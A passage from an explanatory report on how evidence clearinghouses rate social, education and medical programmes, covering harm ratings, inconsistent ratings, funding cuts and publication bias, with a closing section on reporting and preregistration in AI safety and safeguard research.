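| 4 | Evidence Fails to Demonstrate Effect | At least two randomised trials show no improvement over usual care, and the overall evidence does not support a benefit |
| 5 | Concerning Practice | Any one of three grounds: the overall weight of several studies suggests a negative effect; case data suggest a risk of severe or frequent harm that the programme probably caused; or there is a legal or empirical basis for considering the programme a risk of harm, compared with its likely benefits |
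| NR | Not able to be Rated | No published controlled study shows a benefit, but people in the field generally accept the programme |

Only the first ground for level 5 requires outcome studies. A series of well-documented injuries could be enough for the second, without any trial. If the second or third ground applies, a programme cannot get any other rating, including level 1. A programme that has seriously hurt some of the children in it can therefore be rated level 5 even if it has two excellent trials.

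This makes it easier to flag harm but harder to predict a programme's rating. If the quasi-experiment in the example had a positive result and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, the programme could reach level 3. If the result were negative, the first ground would not apply, because it requires more than one study. Reviewers would have to decide whether a single study is an "empirical basis" under the third ground. If they decided it is not, the programme would probably be listed as NR, alongside programmes that nobody has tested.

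The wording also varies. CEBC's *Overview of the Scientific Rating Scale* (2023) mentions data that suggest a risk of harm likely caused by the treatment, but leaves out the requirement that the harm be severe or frequent. A programme developer who read only the overview would wrongly think that harm that is neither severe nor frequent is enough for the rating.

For level 4, reviewers go by what most of the published, peer-reviewed studies show and do not pool the results. This method would have worked poorly for Scared Straight. Five of the seven pooled trials found no statistically significant effect on their own, so counting them suggests "no effect", while pooling them shows harm. The method would also have left out five of the nine trials, including the first Michigan one, because they appeared only in government documents or dissertations.

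### How often programmes do harm

How much evidence a registry should demand depends partly on how common harm is. In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) examined 15 systematic reviews of programmes for individuals and families, covering 574 studies and 645 effects on crime. They found 22 significant harmful effects (3.4 per cent), each from a different study, so about one study in 26 found significant harm. Of the other effects, 391 were null and 232 were beneficial.

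Chance could account for many of the 22. If all 645 programme effects were truly zero, about 16 (2.5 per cent) would still appear significantly harmful. If only the 413 effects that were not beneficial were truly zero, about 10 would. On this rough calculation, between a quarter and a half of the harmful findings are real. Welsh and Rocque warn against treating one harmful effect as proof that a programme is harmful, and ten of the 22 studies also found null or positive effects on other outcomes. Nineteen were quasi-experiments, in which existing differences between the groups may look like harm.

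The harmful findings were also unevenly spread across programme types. Two of the seven Scared Straight trials found significant harm, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result in every 40 trials. Five of the 43 boot camp effects were harmful, when chance would produce about one. Drug courts also had five harmful effects, but out of 154, and 71 of the others were beneficial, so there is little reason to consider drug courts harmful as a group. Repeated harmful results for the same type of programme are much better evidence of harm than a single one.

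The count also misses some harms. It includes only significant effects on crime, so most of the Scared Straight trials appear as null results. It leaves out the Cambridge-Somerville study, which none of the 15 reviews covered. Fifteen of the 22 harmful studies were unpublished, so a registry relying on journals would have missed most of them.

### False alarms and silence

A false alarm can close a programme that helps people, and it may be hard to correct. Petrosino and colleagues note that government agencies would struggle to justify paying for another trial of Scared Straight when so many experts consider it harmful. The producer of the television series objected that the trials were old and the programme had changed. The reviewers answered that the results had not improved between 1967 and 1983. That is a fair reply about the older versions, but only a new trial could settle the question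 for the current ones. An Inconclusive rating at least leaves room for that trial. The drug courts also show that a registry that issued a warning after every harmful result would soon warn people about programmes that usually work.

However, the teenagers in these programmes often have little choice about attending, and the victims of any extra crimes have none. Waiting for several high-quality studies before issuing a warning may take decades. For Scared Straight, 35 years passed between the first Michigan report and the formal review.

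The disagreement is largely about the relative cost of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a programme is harmful, *H* the damage a warning would prevent if it is, and *B* the benefit people would lose if it is not. A warning is worthwhile when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or *p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If a mistaken warning and a missed harm are equally bad, the registry should warn people once harm is more likely than not. If a missed harm is three times as bad, it should warn them once the probability of harm exceeds 25 per cent. By the rough estimate above, a single harmful result would fall short of the first threshold or barely reach it, but would usually pass the second. When a good alternative is available, *B* is small because people who heed a mistaken warning can switch to it, so the threshold falls further.

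None of this justifies rating a programme Inconclusive without mentioning the signs of harm. CrimeSolutions already has a class for encouraging but weaker evidence, and it could add an equivalent for worrying evidence, with the confidence interval shown and a recommendation to run a better trial. CEBC's "Concerning Practice" label is close to this because it indicates possible harm without implying proof. But it covers both programmes with a few alarming cases and programmes that several trials have shown to be harmful, and users need to be able to distinguish them.

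### Why studies miss harm

Researchers usually choose the size of a trial to detect the benefit they hope for, so a smaller harm can go unnoticed. In the California trial, officers arrested 81 per cent of the participants and 67 per cent of the comparison group, but with only 108 young people the difference was not statistically significant. A trial would need about 300 people for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that large.

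Rare harms are even harder to detect. If none of 250 participants suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent (a common approximation divides 3 by the number of people). At that rate, there would be 120 injuries in a programme that serves 10,000 children. This is the best argument for CEBC's use of case data, although without a comparison group, reviewers must judge whether the programme caused the harm.

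Researchers also miss harms they do not measure. The early follow-ups of the Cambridge-Somerville study relied on court records, while McCord also searched health and death records and sent the men questionnaires. Most evaluators of crime prevention programmes stop after 6 or 12 months, which would have been far too soon to detect the harms in this study. McCord (2003) argued that people should treat social programmes as serious interventions with possibly toxic effects.

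A registry's definitions can also omit some harms. CrimeSolutions uses its Negative Effects class only for harm to justice-related outcomes. If a programme reduced arrests but made participants ill, the illness would have no obvious place in the rating. CEBC's level 5 is broader and includes negative effects on the people a programme serves.

Participants' views are a poor substitute for measuring a programme's effect on their behaviour. In Illinois, the young people, their parents and their teachers unanimously supported the prison visits, although the young people who went had slightly more contact with the police afterwards. The California programme improved participants' scores on all eight measures of attitude, but more of them were arrested than in the comparison group.

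A programme can also harm one group without the harm showing in its average result. The California evaluator found that the programme did worse with seriously delinquent teenagers and may have been detrimental to those at higher risk. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, McCord traced much of the harm to boys who had attended summer camps, where they may have encouraged one another's bad behaviour, though counsellors had chosen which boys to send and may have picked those already more likely to get into trouble. Welsh and Rocque found some support for peer influence, since all four harmful programmes for juveniles in their analysis worked with groups. But many successful programmes for young people also work with groups, and five of the harmful programmes for adults worked with people individually.

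## Why registries disagree, and how some have failed

A school district that looks up a programme in two clearinghouses may well find different ratings. *How Consistent Are Meanings of “Evidence-Based”?* (Wadhwa, Zheng and Cook, 2024) examined the rules of 12 clearinghouses that rate education programmes, and compared the ratings that 10 of them had given to 1,359 programmes. Most of the programmes (83 per cent) had been rated by only one clearinghouse. Of those rated by two or more, only about 30 per cent had received similar ratings.

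*What Does ‘Evidence-Based’ Mean?* (Sparks, 2024) reports that when two clearinghouses’ ratings of a programme matched, both considered it ineffective in more than 80 per cent of cases and effective in fewer than 18 per cent. About 230 of the 1,359 programmes had several ratings, and about 70 of those had similar ones, so two clearinghouses agreed that a programme worked in about 12 cases.

Registries agree more easily on low ratings than on high ones because a programme can miss the top class for many reasons. One clearinghouse might mark a tutoring scheme down because nobody has repeated the trial, and another because the benefit faded by the following year. Their ratings would match even though the reviewers found different faults, so two low ratings are not necessarily two independent signs that a programme fails.

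Sparks describes Peer-Assisted Learning Strategies, a programme in which pupils tutor one another in reading and mathematics. Five clearinghouses reviewed it. One recommended the whole programme, another called it promising, and a third recommended it for some outcomes but not others. The other two rated the reading and mathematics versions separately. One of them recommended the mathematics version, and the other found neither version promising. Only some of these verdicts conflict. The clearinghouse that recommended the whole programme and the one that recommended it for some outcomes may be describing the same results. But the two that rated the mathematics version separately cannot both be right unless they mean different things by a recommendation.

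In *Considerations for Evidence Frameworks in Education Research*, Taylor, Michaelson and Davis (2021) compared three clearinghouses, including the What Works Clearinghouse, and found the same difference in what each one rates. Some rate a programme as a whole, and others rate each group of outcomes. The three also gave different weight to the researchers' independence.

### What a top rating requires

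All 12 education clearinghouses value randomised trials. Wadhwa and colleagues traced most of the inconsistency to a later step, deciding whether a high rating requires an effect to be found again in another study or to persist after the programme ends. Their conference paper *Research Clearinghouses and Standards of Evidence* looked beyond education and found fairly uniform standards for randomised trials across policy fields, but very large differences in how clearinghouses treat quasi-experiments.

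The table applies the published rules of five clearinghouses to an invented trial to show how much these rules matter. It ignores the clearinghouses' limits on subject matter. In the trial, researchers randomly assign 400 pupils in four schools to a programme or a comparison group. The programme has a statistically significant effect size of 0.25, and the results appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Nobody tests the pupils again later or repeats the trial. Three of the sets of rules come from *How to Be an Informed Consumer of Evidence Ratings* (Bergum, Grigg and colleagues, 2019), which compares six clearinghouses covering health, education and social programmes.

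| Clearinghouse | Likely rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What Works Clearinghouse | Strong (Tier 1), the highest | One sound trial is enough if it covers several sites and at least 350 people |
| Healthy Communities Institute | Evidence-based practice, the highest | One study with a significant improvement is enough |
| Rural Health Information Hub | Effective, the second of four | The highest rating requires a published review of the approach |
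| CEBC | Promising (level 3) | Level 2 requires an effect that lasts at least six months |
| Best Evidence Encyclopedia | Limited: weak evidence of modest effects | Every higher rating requires at least two studies |

One clearinghouse rates the trial's evidence "strong" and another rates it "weak", although their reviewers would agree on every number in the trial. The same label can also cover very different evidence. The Healthy Communities Institute can call a programme an "evidence-based practice" if outcomes improved significantly from before the programme to after it, even without a comparison group. The Rural Health Information Hub uses "evidence-based" only for programmes that have a review in a peer-reviewed publication and have been used in more than one place.

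A strict rule on replication would exclude many programmes. Sparks cites Jean Stockard, an emerita professor at the University of Oregon, who found that half of the What Works Clearinghouse's reports on programmes relied on a single study. If the clearinghouse required a second study for its top rating, none of those programmes could have earned it. In a report on its own future, the Institute of Education Sciences attributes the shortage of second studies to researchers typically wanting to break new ground and having little incentive to repeat someone else's work. An effective programme may therefore miss a top rating only because nobody wanted to run a second trial.

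The lenient rule has the opposite weakness, because a single good result may be due to luck or an unusually capable head teacher. Requiring a second trial makes more sense when a mistake would be expensive to reverse, as when a state buys textbooks for every school, than for a cheap programme that a school can drop after a term.

### One Summer Plus and mixed evidence

Some disputes are about a single clearinghouse's rating. Sara Heller, an economist at the University of Michigan, evaluated One Summer Plus, the summer jobs programme mentioned earlier. Over 16 months, participants had 43 per cent fewer arrests for violent crime than a control group. *Science* published the study under a title stating that summer jobs reduce violence. CrimeSolutions reviewed only this study and rated the programme "no effects". Heller appealed, and her appeal was still open when The Trace reported on it in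 2021.

The critics were right that CrimeSolutions had labelled mixed evidence as failure. The agency argued in its defence that parts of the study were not significant. That could explain why it didn't give a positive rating, but it doesn't justify a rating of "no effects", which contradicts the main finding of the only study reviewed.

Their argument was weaker if they meant that one significant outcome should have been enough, because one of several outcomes could be significant by chance. The finding on violence is more trustworthy if Heller named violent crime as a main outcome before seeing the data than if it was picked from a long list afterward. Reviewers should check which was the case before choosing a rating, and tell readers what they found.

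Jennifer Doleac's suggested label, "more research needed", would have been an improvement, but it would have grouped One Summer Plus with programmes that nobody has tested properly. What Works for Health, a clearinghouse at the University of Wisconsin, avoids this. Bergum and colleagues, who run it, explain that it uses "mixed evidence" when strong studies disagree and "insufficient evidence" when there are too few studies. The Community Guide, which covers public health, uses "insufficient evidence" for both.

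CrimeSolutions began rating each outcome separately in 2025, which addresses most of the complaint. Under its published scoring method, if a sound study found these results, One Summer Plus would be rated at least Promising for violent crime, and Effective if the study received full marks for quality. The null results would still appear under the outcomes they concern.

Separate ratings would not resolve the dispute over the Bronx Defenders, a New York organisation that gives poor defendants a lawyer and help with related social and legal problems. Researchers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania found that its approach cut time in pretrial detention by 9 per cent, incarceration by 16 per cent and sentence length by 24 per cent. It did not significantly reduce convictions or rearrests, and CrimeSolutions again gave a rating of "no effects". Paul Heaton, one of the researchers, objected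 that most people would welcome a programme that released more prisoners without making the public less safe.

If Heaton is right about the goal, a null result on rearrests is good news, but the current scale would still rate it Ineffective if the study was of high quality. His argument requires a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out a meaningful rise in rearrests, not just a non-significant result. The bank would face the same problem if it loosened its chatbot filter to stop blocking customers whose cards were stolen. It would hope for no increase in harmful answers, but a registry that counted only reductions as success would record the change as a failure.

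It is hard to say how many ratings had these faults. By 2021 CrimeSolutions had assessed 630 programmes and rated 91 of them "effective" and just over 150 "no effects". Most of the ratings The Trace examined involved mixed results, but its reporter was investigating disputed cases, which may not represent the rest. One was for a Seattle police training course that reduced the use of force but not complaints or arrests. The researchers appealed against the "no effects" rating and lost.

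Researchers had appealed fewer than 20 ratings in all, but this is weak evidence that most were satisfied. Until then, the agency had notified a study's authors only when a programme was about to receive a positive rating, so researchers had little chance to correct mistakes in the ratings they were most likely to contest. The agency promised to start notifying them of "no effects" ratings too.

### Why some disagreement is reasonable

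Clearinghouses serve different people, so they have some reason to use different rules. Weiss and Pollard make this case on behalf of the What Works Clearinghouse in *Looking for evidence outside of the scope of the WWC?*, which attributes the differences between federal reviews to the missions of the agencies behind them. Education Week (2024) reported a comparison with car magazines, whose reviewers may describe the same vehicle differently without being unscientific.

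The argument works well for lasting effects. A head teacher who wants pupils to pass an exam in June can reasonably choose a tutoring programme whose benefit fades by the following year, but a child welfare agency trying to prevent abuse needs a programme whose effects last.

Evidence for ESSA, a website at Johns Hopkins University that rates programmes against the federal evidence tiers, accepts studies as short as 12 weeks. *The Myth of the Evidence-Based Curriculum*, by Polikoff and Scollan-Rowley, argues that this is too short for a core curriculum, which should be studied for at least a full school year. The paper also calls for larger samples and more credit for careful quasi-experiments. Polikoff and Scollan-Rowley have experience consulting for curriculum companies, which might find randomised trials inconvenient. But longer and larger studies would also be harder for those companies,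 so self-interest doesn't explain the whole proposal.

Differing purposes are a poor excuse for registries' disagreements when users cannot see what those purposes are. A county official who finds "evidence-based" on two websites has no reason to suspect that one of them accepts studies without a comparison group. Differing purposes also do not explain why so few clearinghouses report failures. Of the six that Bergum and colleagues compared, only What Works for Health and The Community Guide had an unfavourable rating category. The Community Guide's category, "recommended against", covers both useless and harmful interventions. Combining the two can mislead people, for the reasons already seen with Scared Straight.

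A clearinghouse rates a programme by applying a rule to a finding, and it needs to publish both. In the invented trial, the finding is an effect size of 0.25 among 400 pupils, measured once at the end of the programme. The rule determines whether that is enough for a top rating. A reader who has both can disagree with the rule and still use the finding.

The What Works Clearinghouse makes this possible by offering the data from its study reviews as a download on its *Find What Works* page. A district that cares about replication could search the data for programmes with at least two sound studies, whatever their official rating. Similarly, an entry for the bank's filter would need to include the grade, the number of harmful answers with and without the filter, the confidence interval and the types of attack tested. The rule also needs a date so that readers don't mistake a change in scoring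 for a new finding. CrimeSolutions, for example, withdrew three ratings because of a change in scoring.

### When the funding stops

Clearinghouses also fail because nobody pays to maintain them. The National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices (NREPP) rated programmes for mental health and addiction on behalf of the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration. Its funding ended in January 2018. Bergum and colleagues note in their inventory of clearinghouses that the link to NREPP's rating rules no longer worked. The Results First database still included NREPP that November, so a county official could find a programme's NREPP rating there but could not follow the link to see what it meant.

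The What Works Clearinghouse has come close to a similar end. The Institute of Education Sciences notes that the law that established it does not name the clearinghouse, which gives the government considerable freedom to shrink it. In early 2025 the government cancelled a $23.3 million contract within a month of its start. The contractor was to help outside evaluators of federally funded projects meet the clearinghouse's research standards, but the contract ended before any of that help could begin, according to the institute's record, *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)*.

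That June, the Department of Education disclosed in a court filing that it had reinstated or would reinstate 20 of 101 cancelled research contracts. KQED's *Education Department Reinstates Some Research and Data Activities* reported that these 20 included a contract to operate the clearinghouse, but none to produce new content for it. Without new content the site would have become an archive, but reviewers went on to complete the 271 study reviews mentioned earlier.

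They did so after the institute had become much smaller. AACRAO's *Inspector General Report Investigates Full Scope of DOGE Cuts at ED* (2026), a summary from an association of college registrars, reports that the institute lost 97 contracts worth $1.1 billion and all but 30 of its 191 staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Getting ‘What Works’ in Education into the Hands of Teachers and Students*, written by a team that had advised on improving the clearinghouse, concludes that the cuts badly damaged the institute's ability to make the improvements.

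Funding has slowly begun to return. *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding* (Sawchuk and Lieberman, 2026) reported in August that the institute was planning its first research grant competition in more than 15 months. At the end of June, the institute still had about $223 million from its 2025 budget that would expire after 30 September. New grants might produce more studies for the clearinghouse to review, but they would not pay for the reviews. Amber Northern, who led the review of the institute, told Sawchuk and Lieberman that the reorganisation so far appeared to cover only research and not some of the institute's other functions. Her proposal that the clearinghouse stop reviewing individual studies and programmes therefore appears unresolved.

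If the department adopts that proposal, the existing programme ratings will gradually go out of date, as NREPP's did. The institute says the clearinghouse's most comprehensive products can take up to three years, so ratings could be out of date even if the reviews continue. Reading programmes may change little in that time, but a registry of AI safeguards that worked at that pace would often publish its ratings after developers had replaced the models tested.

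## Why failed and null results go unreported, and what brings them out

Suppose 20 teams each test the same useless safeguard, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a benefit. The chance that all 20 avoid this mistake is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one team reports a success. If the other teams publish nothing, a bank looking for a safeguard will find only favourable results and no reason to doubt them, even if the teams that reported them were honest.

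More testing does not help if teams publish only their successes. Suppose 20 teams test each of 100 safeguards, of which 10 work. Each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit of a working safeguard and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a benefit in a useless one. All 10 working safeguards will almost certainly have at least one success, but so will about 58 of the 90 useless ones. If only the successes are published, about 85 per cent of the safeguards with a favourable study will therefore be useless. Anyone who could see all the results could easily tell the two groups apart, because a working safeguard would succeed in about 16 of its 20 tests and a useless one in about 1.

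Selective reporting also exaggerates the effects of safeguards that do work. Suppose the bank's filter really cuts harmful answers by 0.8 percentage points. In the small trial described earlier, with 500 conversations in each group, a drop of that size was not significant. With 10 harmful answers in the unfiltered group, the drop would be significant only if the filtered group had 2 or fewer. Teams that published only significant results would therefore publish a trial like this only if it found a drop of at least 1.6 percentage points, twice the real one.

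### Sellers who wait for a good grade

The people who sell a programme can often decide whether a clearinghouse sees their results. *The What Works Marketplace* (Neuhoff, Axworthy and colleagues, 2015), a report for the consultancy Bridgespan, draws on interviews with people who produce and use evidence on education and child welfare programmes. One seller admitted to staying off a clearinghouse that let sellers choose when to be rated: "we chose not to until we can get an A rating". The seller is anonymous, and we can't tell from one remark how common the practice is. A county official who looked for that programme and found nothing could not have known that its seller was waiting for better results.

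Sellers were also reluctant to share negative or ambiguous findings when they did not know how a clearinghouse would present them. Bridgespan blames this partly on rating scales with too few classes. If the only verdicts are a recommendation and a failure, a seller with mixed results has good reason to keep them private. Adding a class for inconclusive evidence might therefore bring in more studies and describe them more accurately.

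Clearinghouses had their own reasons for leaving failures out. Some saw their job as listing what works, and some worried that users would assume every listed programme was effective. Others needed sellers to submit studies and did not want to discourage them. The most common explanation was a lack of resources, which led clearinghouses to review the programmes most likely to pass, as Bridgespan found. More money would help with that, but not with a clearinghouse's dependence on the companies it rates. A clearinghouse that searches for studies itself can rate a programme without the seller's cooperation, though it will still miss anything the seller never released.

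*Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much the seller's involvement changes the measured effect. It compared What Works Clearinghouse studies that programme developers had run or paid for with those by independent researchers. For the same programme, the developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large on average.

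The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, which covered an earlier draft, reported 96 independent studies and 73 with a link to the programme developer. Only 18 programmes had both kinds, and the draft put the difference between the two at 80 per cent for those programmes. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but every estimate is large.

Studies of education programmes find larger effects when the developer commissions them than when they are independent, and there are several possible explanations. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, a one-page summary, cites some evidence that programme developers bury disappointing findings. Funders usually expect independent researchers to report whatever the result, but a company that paid for its own study can withhold it. Rebecca Wolf, the lead author, suspected that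 companies "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away", according to The Hechinger Report. Companies may also design their own tests of pupils' progress or drop struggling pupils from the programme group. Wolf found one company study that excluded pupils after the researchers had randomly selected them for the programme.

A more innocent possibility is that developers deliver their programmes better. They know the product well and may train teachers more thoroughly than a school would on its own. The larger effect would then be real, but a school that bought the programme without the extra help would see a smaller one.

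The gap exists even though the studies came from a clearinghouse known for strict reviews. Reviewers can check how many pupils dropped out of a study or whether its outcome measure was fair, but only for the studies they receive.

### What happened to 105 antidepressant trials

Researchers can measure selective reporting directly only if they have a complete list of the studies that took place. Antidepressants are the best-known case because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has such a list. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* explains that companies must register the trials they intend to use in an application, so the FDA's reviews can serve as both a register of studies and a record of their results.

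*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* (De Vries et al., 2018) traced 105 trials from the FDA's files to the medical journals. The FDA had judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. In this field, a "negative" trial is usually one with a null result, not one in which the drug made patients worse.

| What readers of the journals saw | Positive trials | Negative or questionable trials |
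|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 27 |
| A positive result | 52 | 10 |
| An unfavourable result, with an abstract claiming that the drug worked | 0 | 5 |
| An unfavourable result, presented as such | 0 | 10 |

Judging by their abstracts, 67 of the 77 published trials (87 per cent) appeared to support the drugs. The FDA's figure for all the trials, published and unpublished, was 50 per cent. Unpublished trials account for most of the difference, but ten articles also reported an unfavourable result as positive by omitting outcomes or presenting a secondary outcome as the main one. A registry of every published paper would have missed the 28 unpublished trials, all but one of them negative or questionable, and recorded the ten misreported trials as successes.

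A company can also hide an unsuccessful trial by pooling it with two successful ones in a single article and reporting only the combined result. Clearinghouses pool studies too, but they are supposed to find all the eligible ones first and show the result of each.

The distortion also varied from drug to drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* summarises the results for 12 older drugs. Using the FDA's data instead of the journals' cut the apparent effect of one drug by 10 per cent and of another by 41 per cent. If every effect had shrunk by the same proportion, doctors would have overrated all the drugs but could still have ranked them correctly. Uneven reporting can make the wrong drug look best. A bank comparing two chatbot filters would have the same problem if one vendor published all of its tests and the other only its successes.

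Journals are only partly to blame for unreported null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study of social science experiments that had all gone through the same research programme. Those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Many null results therefore never reached an editor. Journals that welcome null results would help only if researchers also had a reason to spend weeks writing them up. A registry could make reporting easier by accepting a short structured entry instead of a paper.

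### What registration changed

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers have since looked for signs that registering trials changed the results reported. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent).

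A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Registration is a plausible cause because a researcher who has publicly named a main outcome cannot quietly replace it with a more favorable one. An expensive government trial is hard to hide, so registration probably helped more here by preventing such switches than by revealing unpublished trials. If so, some of the 17 earlier successes may have been false positives.

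But a before-and-after count has the same weakness here as it would in a test of the bank's filter, because registration was not the only thing that changed. Care for heart patients improved over those decades, which left less room for a new drug to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, a 2026 study, covered 35 fertility trials in leading medical journals. The share with null results rose from 60 per cent in 2010–2015 to 75 per cent in 2021–2025, long after registration had become standard, while the share with at least 700 participants rose from 20 to 83 per cent. Null results can therefore become more common without a new registration rule, though the numbers here are very small, with only five trials in the first period.

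Antidepressants provide a second comparison. Medical journals began requiring trial registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies and researchers to post the results of many trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared 74 trials of older drugs with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013.

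| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative trials that journals reported in line with the FDA's verdict | 11% | 47% |
| Amount by which journals inflated the average effect size | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Median number of participants per trial | 148 | 440 |

Reporting improved, but more than half of the newer negative trials still went unpublished or appeared in a misleading form. For the newer drugs, the average effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, so the published figure was still about a fifth too high. Reporting was especially poor for the antidepressant vilazodone. The FDA reviewed seven trials of the drug, and journals published both of the positive trials but none of the five negative ones.

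The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the new rules, because the newer trials were also three times as large and tested different drugs. Large trials are harder to abandon quietly, even without such rules. The 47 per cent figure is also a rough estimate, because the newer group included only 15 negative trials.

ClinicalTrials.gov shows a similar improvement. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that the share of completed trials with posted results rose to 36 per cent for 2007, from between 9 and 25 per cent for earlier years. Among trials that reported, the median delay fell from 29 months for 2007 to 10 months for 2020. This fall may be partly an illusion, because a trial that began in 2020 could be counted only if it finished and reported quickly. The shares also do not measure compliance, since the law does not cover every trial on the site.

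DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* that 41 per cent of the trials legally required to report results had done so within the one-year deadline, and 64 per cent had reported at all. The register did not ensure that researchers reported, but it allowed outsiders to count and name those who had not.

### Reporting in AI safety research

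Nobody has a complete list of the tests that AI developers and researchers have run on safeguards, so nobody can calculate how many went unreported. The available evidence is indirect and concerns research habits that would allow selective reporting.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. None of them cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. For a count of zero, the upper end comes from a simple formula, where *n* is the number of papers:

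upper limit = 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84) = 3.84 ÷ 13.84 = 27.8%

The true share could therefore be more than one paper in four. Navaie argues that even this would show that independent verification is not common, which is fair if the ten papers are typical. But he coded them alone, and his test may be too strict. Replications usually come after publication, so a paper can rarely cite its own. A better test would also search for later work that checked the claim. Navaie is conducting a fuller study of at least 30 papers with a second coder. If none of those 30 had been independently verified, the upper limit would fall to about 11 per cent.

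The same pilot found that nine of the ten papers openly discussed their limitations, so researchers in this field do not seem unusually boastful. But the papers lack independent confirmation.

Preregistration also appears to be rare. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation but gives no count. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that AI conferences and journals do not require it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, held preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions compared with the main conference.

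Gringras's own study shows what preregistration can add. He tested whether six leading models became less safe inside "scaffolds", software that organises a model's work, for instance by splitting a task among several copies of the model. Before collecting the main data, he registered that he would treat a change of up to 2 percentage points in either direction as too small to matter. The average effects of two of the three scaffolds fell within that range, which is an informative null result like the one from the bank's large trial. The third scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

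The study also shows how much room AI researchers have to choose a result. Gringras used a language model to judge the answers. A simpler method, searching for words typical of refusals, would have changed four out of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them. A team could try both methods and report only the more flattering one, even if it disclosed every experiment.

After registering the study, Gringras realised that one set of questions did not measure sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), as he had thought it did. He added a different set and recorded the change publicly. Because the original plan was also public, readers can judge whether he had a good reason for the change.

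### Attacks, defences and missing failures

Research on AI security may also favour attacks over defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences. At security conferences, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 189 to 90. Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish because an attack has to work only once, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it.

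The counts alone do not prove this. Researchers may need to understand a threat before they can defend against it, and four leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS, had more defence papers than attack papers. Zhang also points out that companies often keep their defences secret, so defences would be underrepresented in published work even if journals treated attack and defence papers equally.

For a registry of AI safeguards, it matters more which failures reach the public. Someone who breaks another team's safeguard can publish the attack, so AI research rewards outsiders for exposing failures in a way that education research rarely does. But it rewards them for clever attacks, and an engineer who finds that a filter makes no difference to ordinary harmful requests has much less to publish. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also conclude that AI researchers seldom publish negative results.

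Failed attacks can also go unreported. If 20 teams attack a filter and one gets through, only the successful attack may be published, which could make the filter look weaker than it is. This bias matters less when judging how well the filter stops a determined criminal, who needs only one method that works, than when judging how well it handles customers who occasionally type something harmful. A registry entry should therefore record how many attacks the testers tried as well as whether any succeeded.

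Some AI developers publish disappointing results. In March 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a model, had done worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests. The team said it would give this line of research lower priority, and other teams could use the result to decide what to work on. Such examples don't show how many unfavourable results developers leave unpublished.

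Missing results may matter more as AI systems begin to do research. Chauhan argues that a system that reads mostly successes will propose ideas that people have already tried without success, and that its own papers will add to the imbalance. He estimates that a typical automated process could multiply the distortion by 2.18. That figure is the product of three values he chose (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), so it illustrates the argument rather than measuring the effect. His proposal for databases of null results does not depend on this estimate.

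### What might bring the failures out

A legal duty to report results is the most powerful remedy where an authority controls something companies need. The FDA has the missing antidepressant trials because companies cannot sell a new drug without FDA approval. The duty to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov was less effective because many researchers missed the deadline and kept working. A law on AI safeguards would need similar leverage, such as making reporting a condition of selling to the government.

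It would also have to define what counts as a test. A drug trial takes months or years and involves hospitals and patients, so many people know it is happening. An AI developer can test a filter in an afternoon and may run hundreds of variations in a week. Registering every run would produce a huge, mostly useless list. A more practical rule would cover any test that a company cites in public or to a customer, along with every other test of the same version for the same purpose.

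Cheap testing also weakens preregistration. A vendor could run 20 private tests, choose the most favourable set-up, register it as though it were new and then run it again. An independent evaluator can guard against this by testing with attacks and harmless requests that the vendor has never seen. The evaluator should still register the test before it starts, so that the vendor cannot cancel the report if the results are bad.

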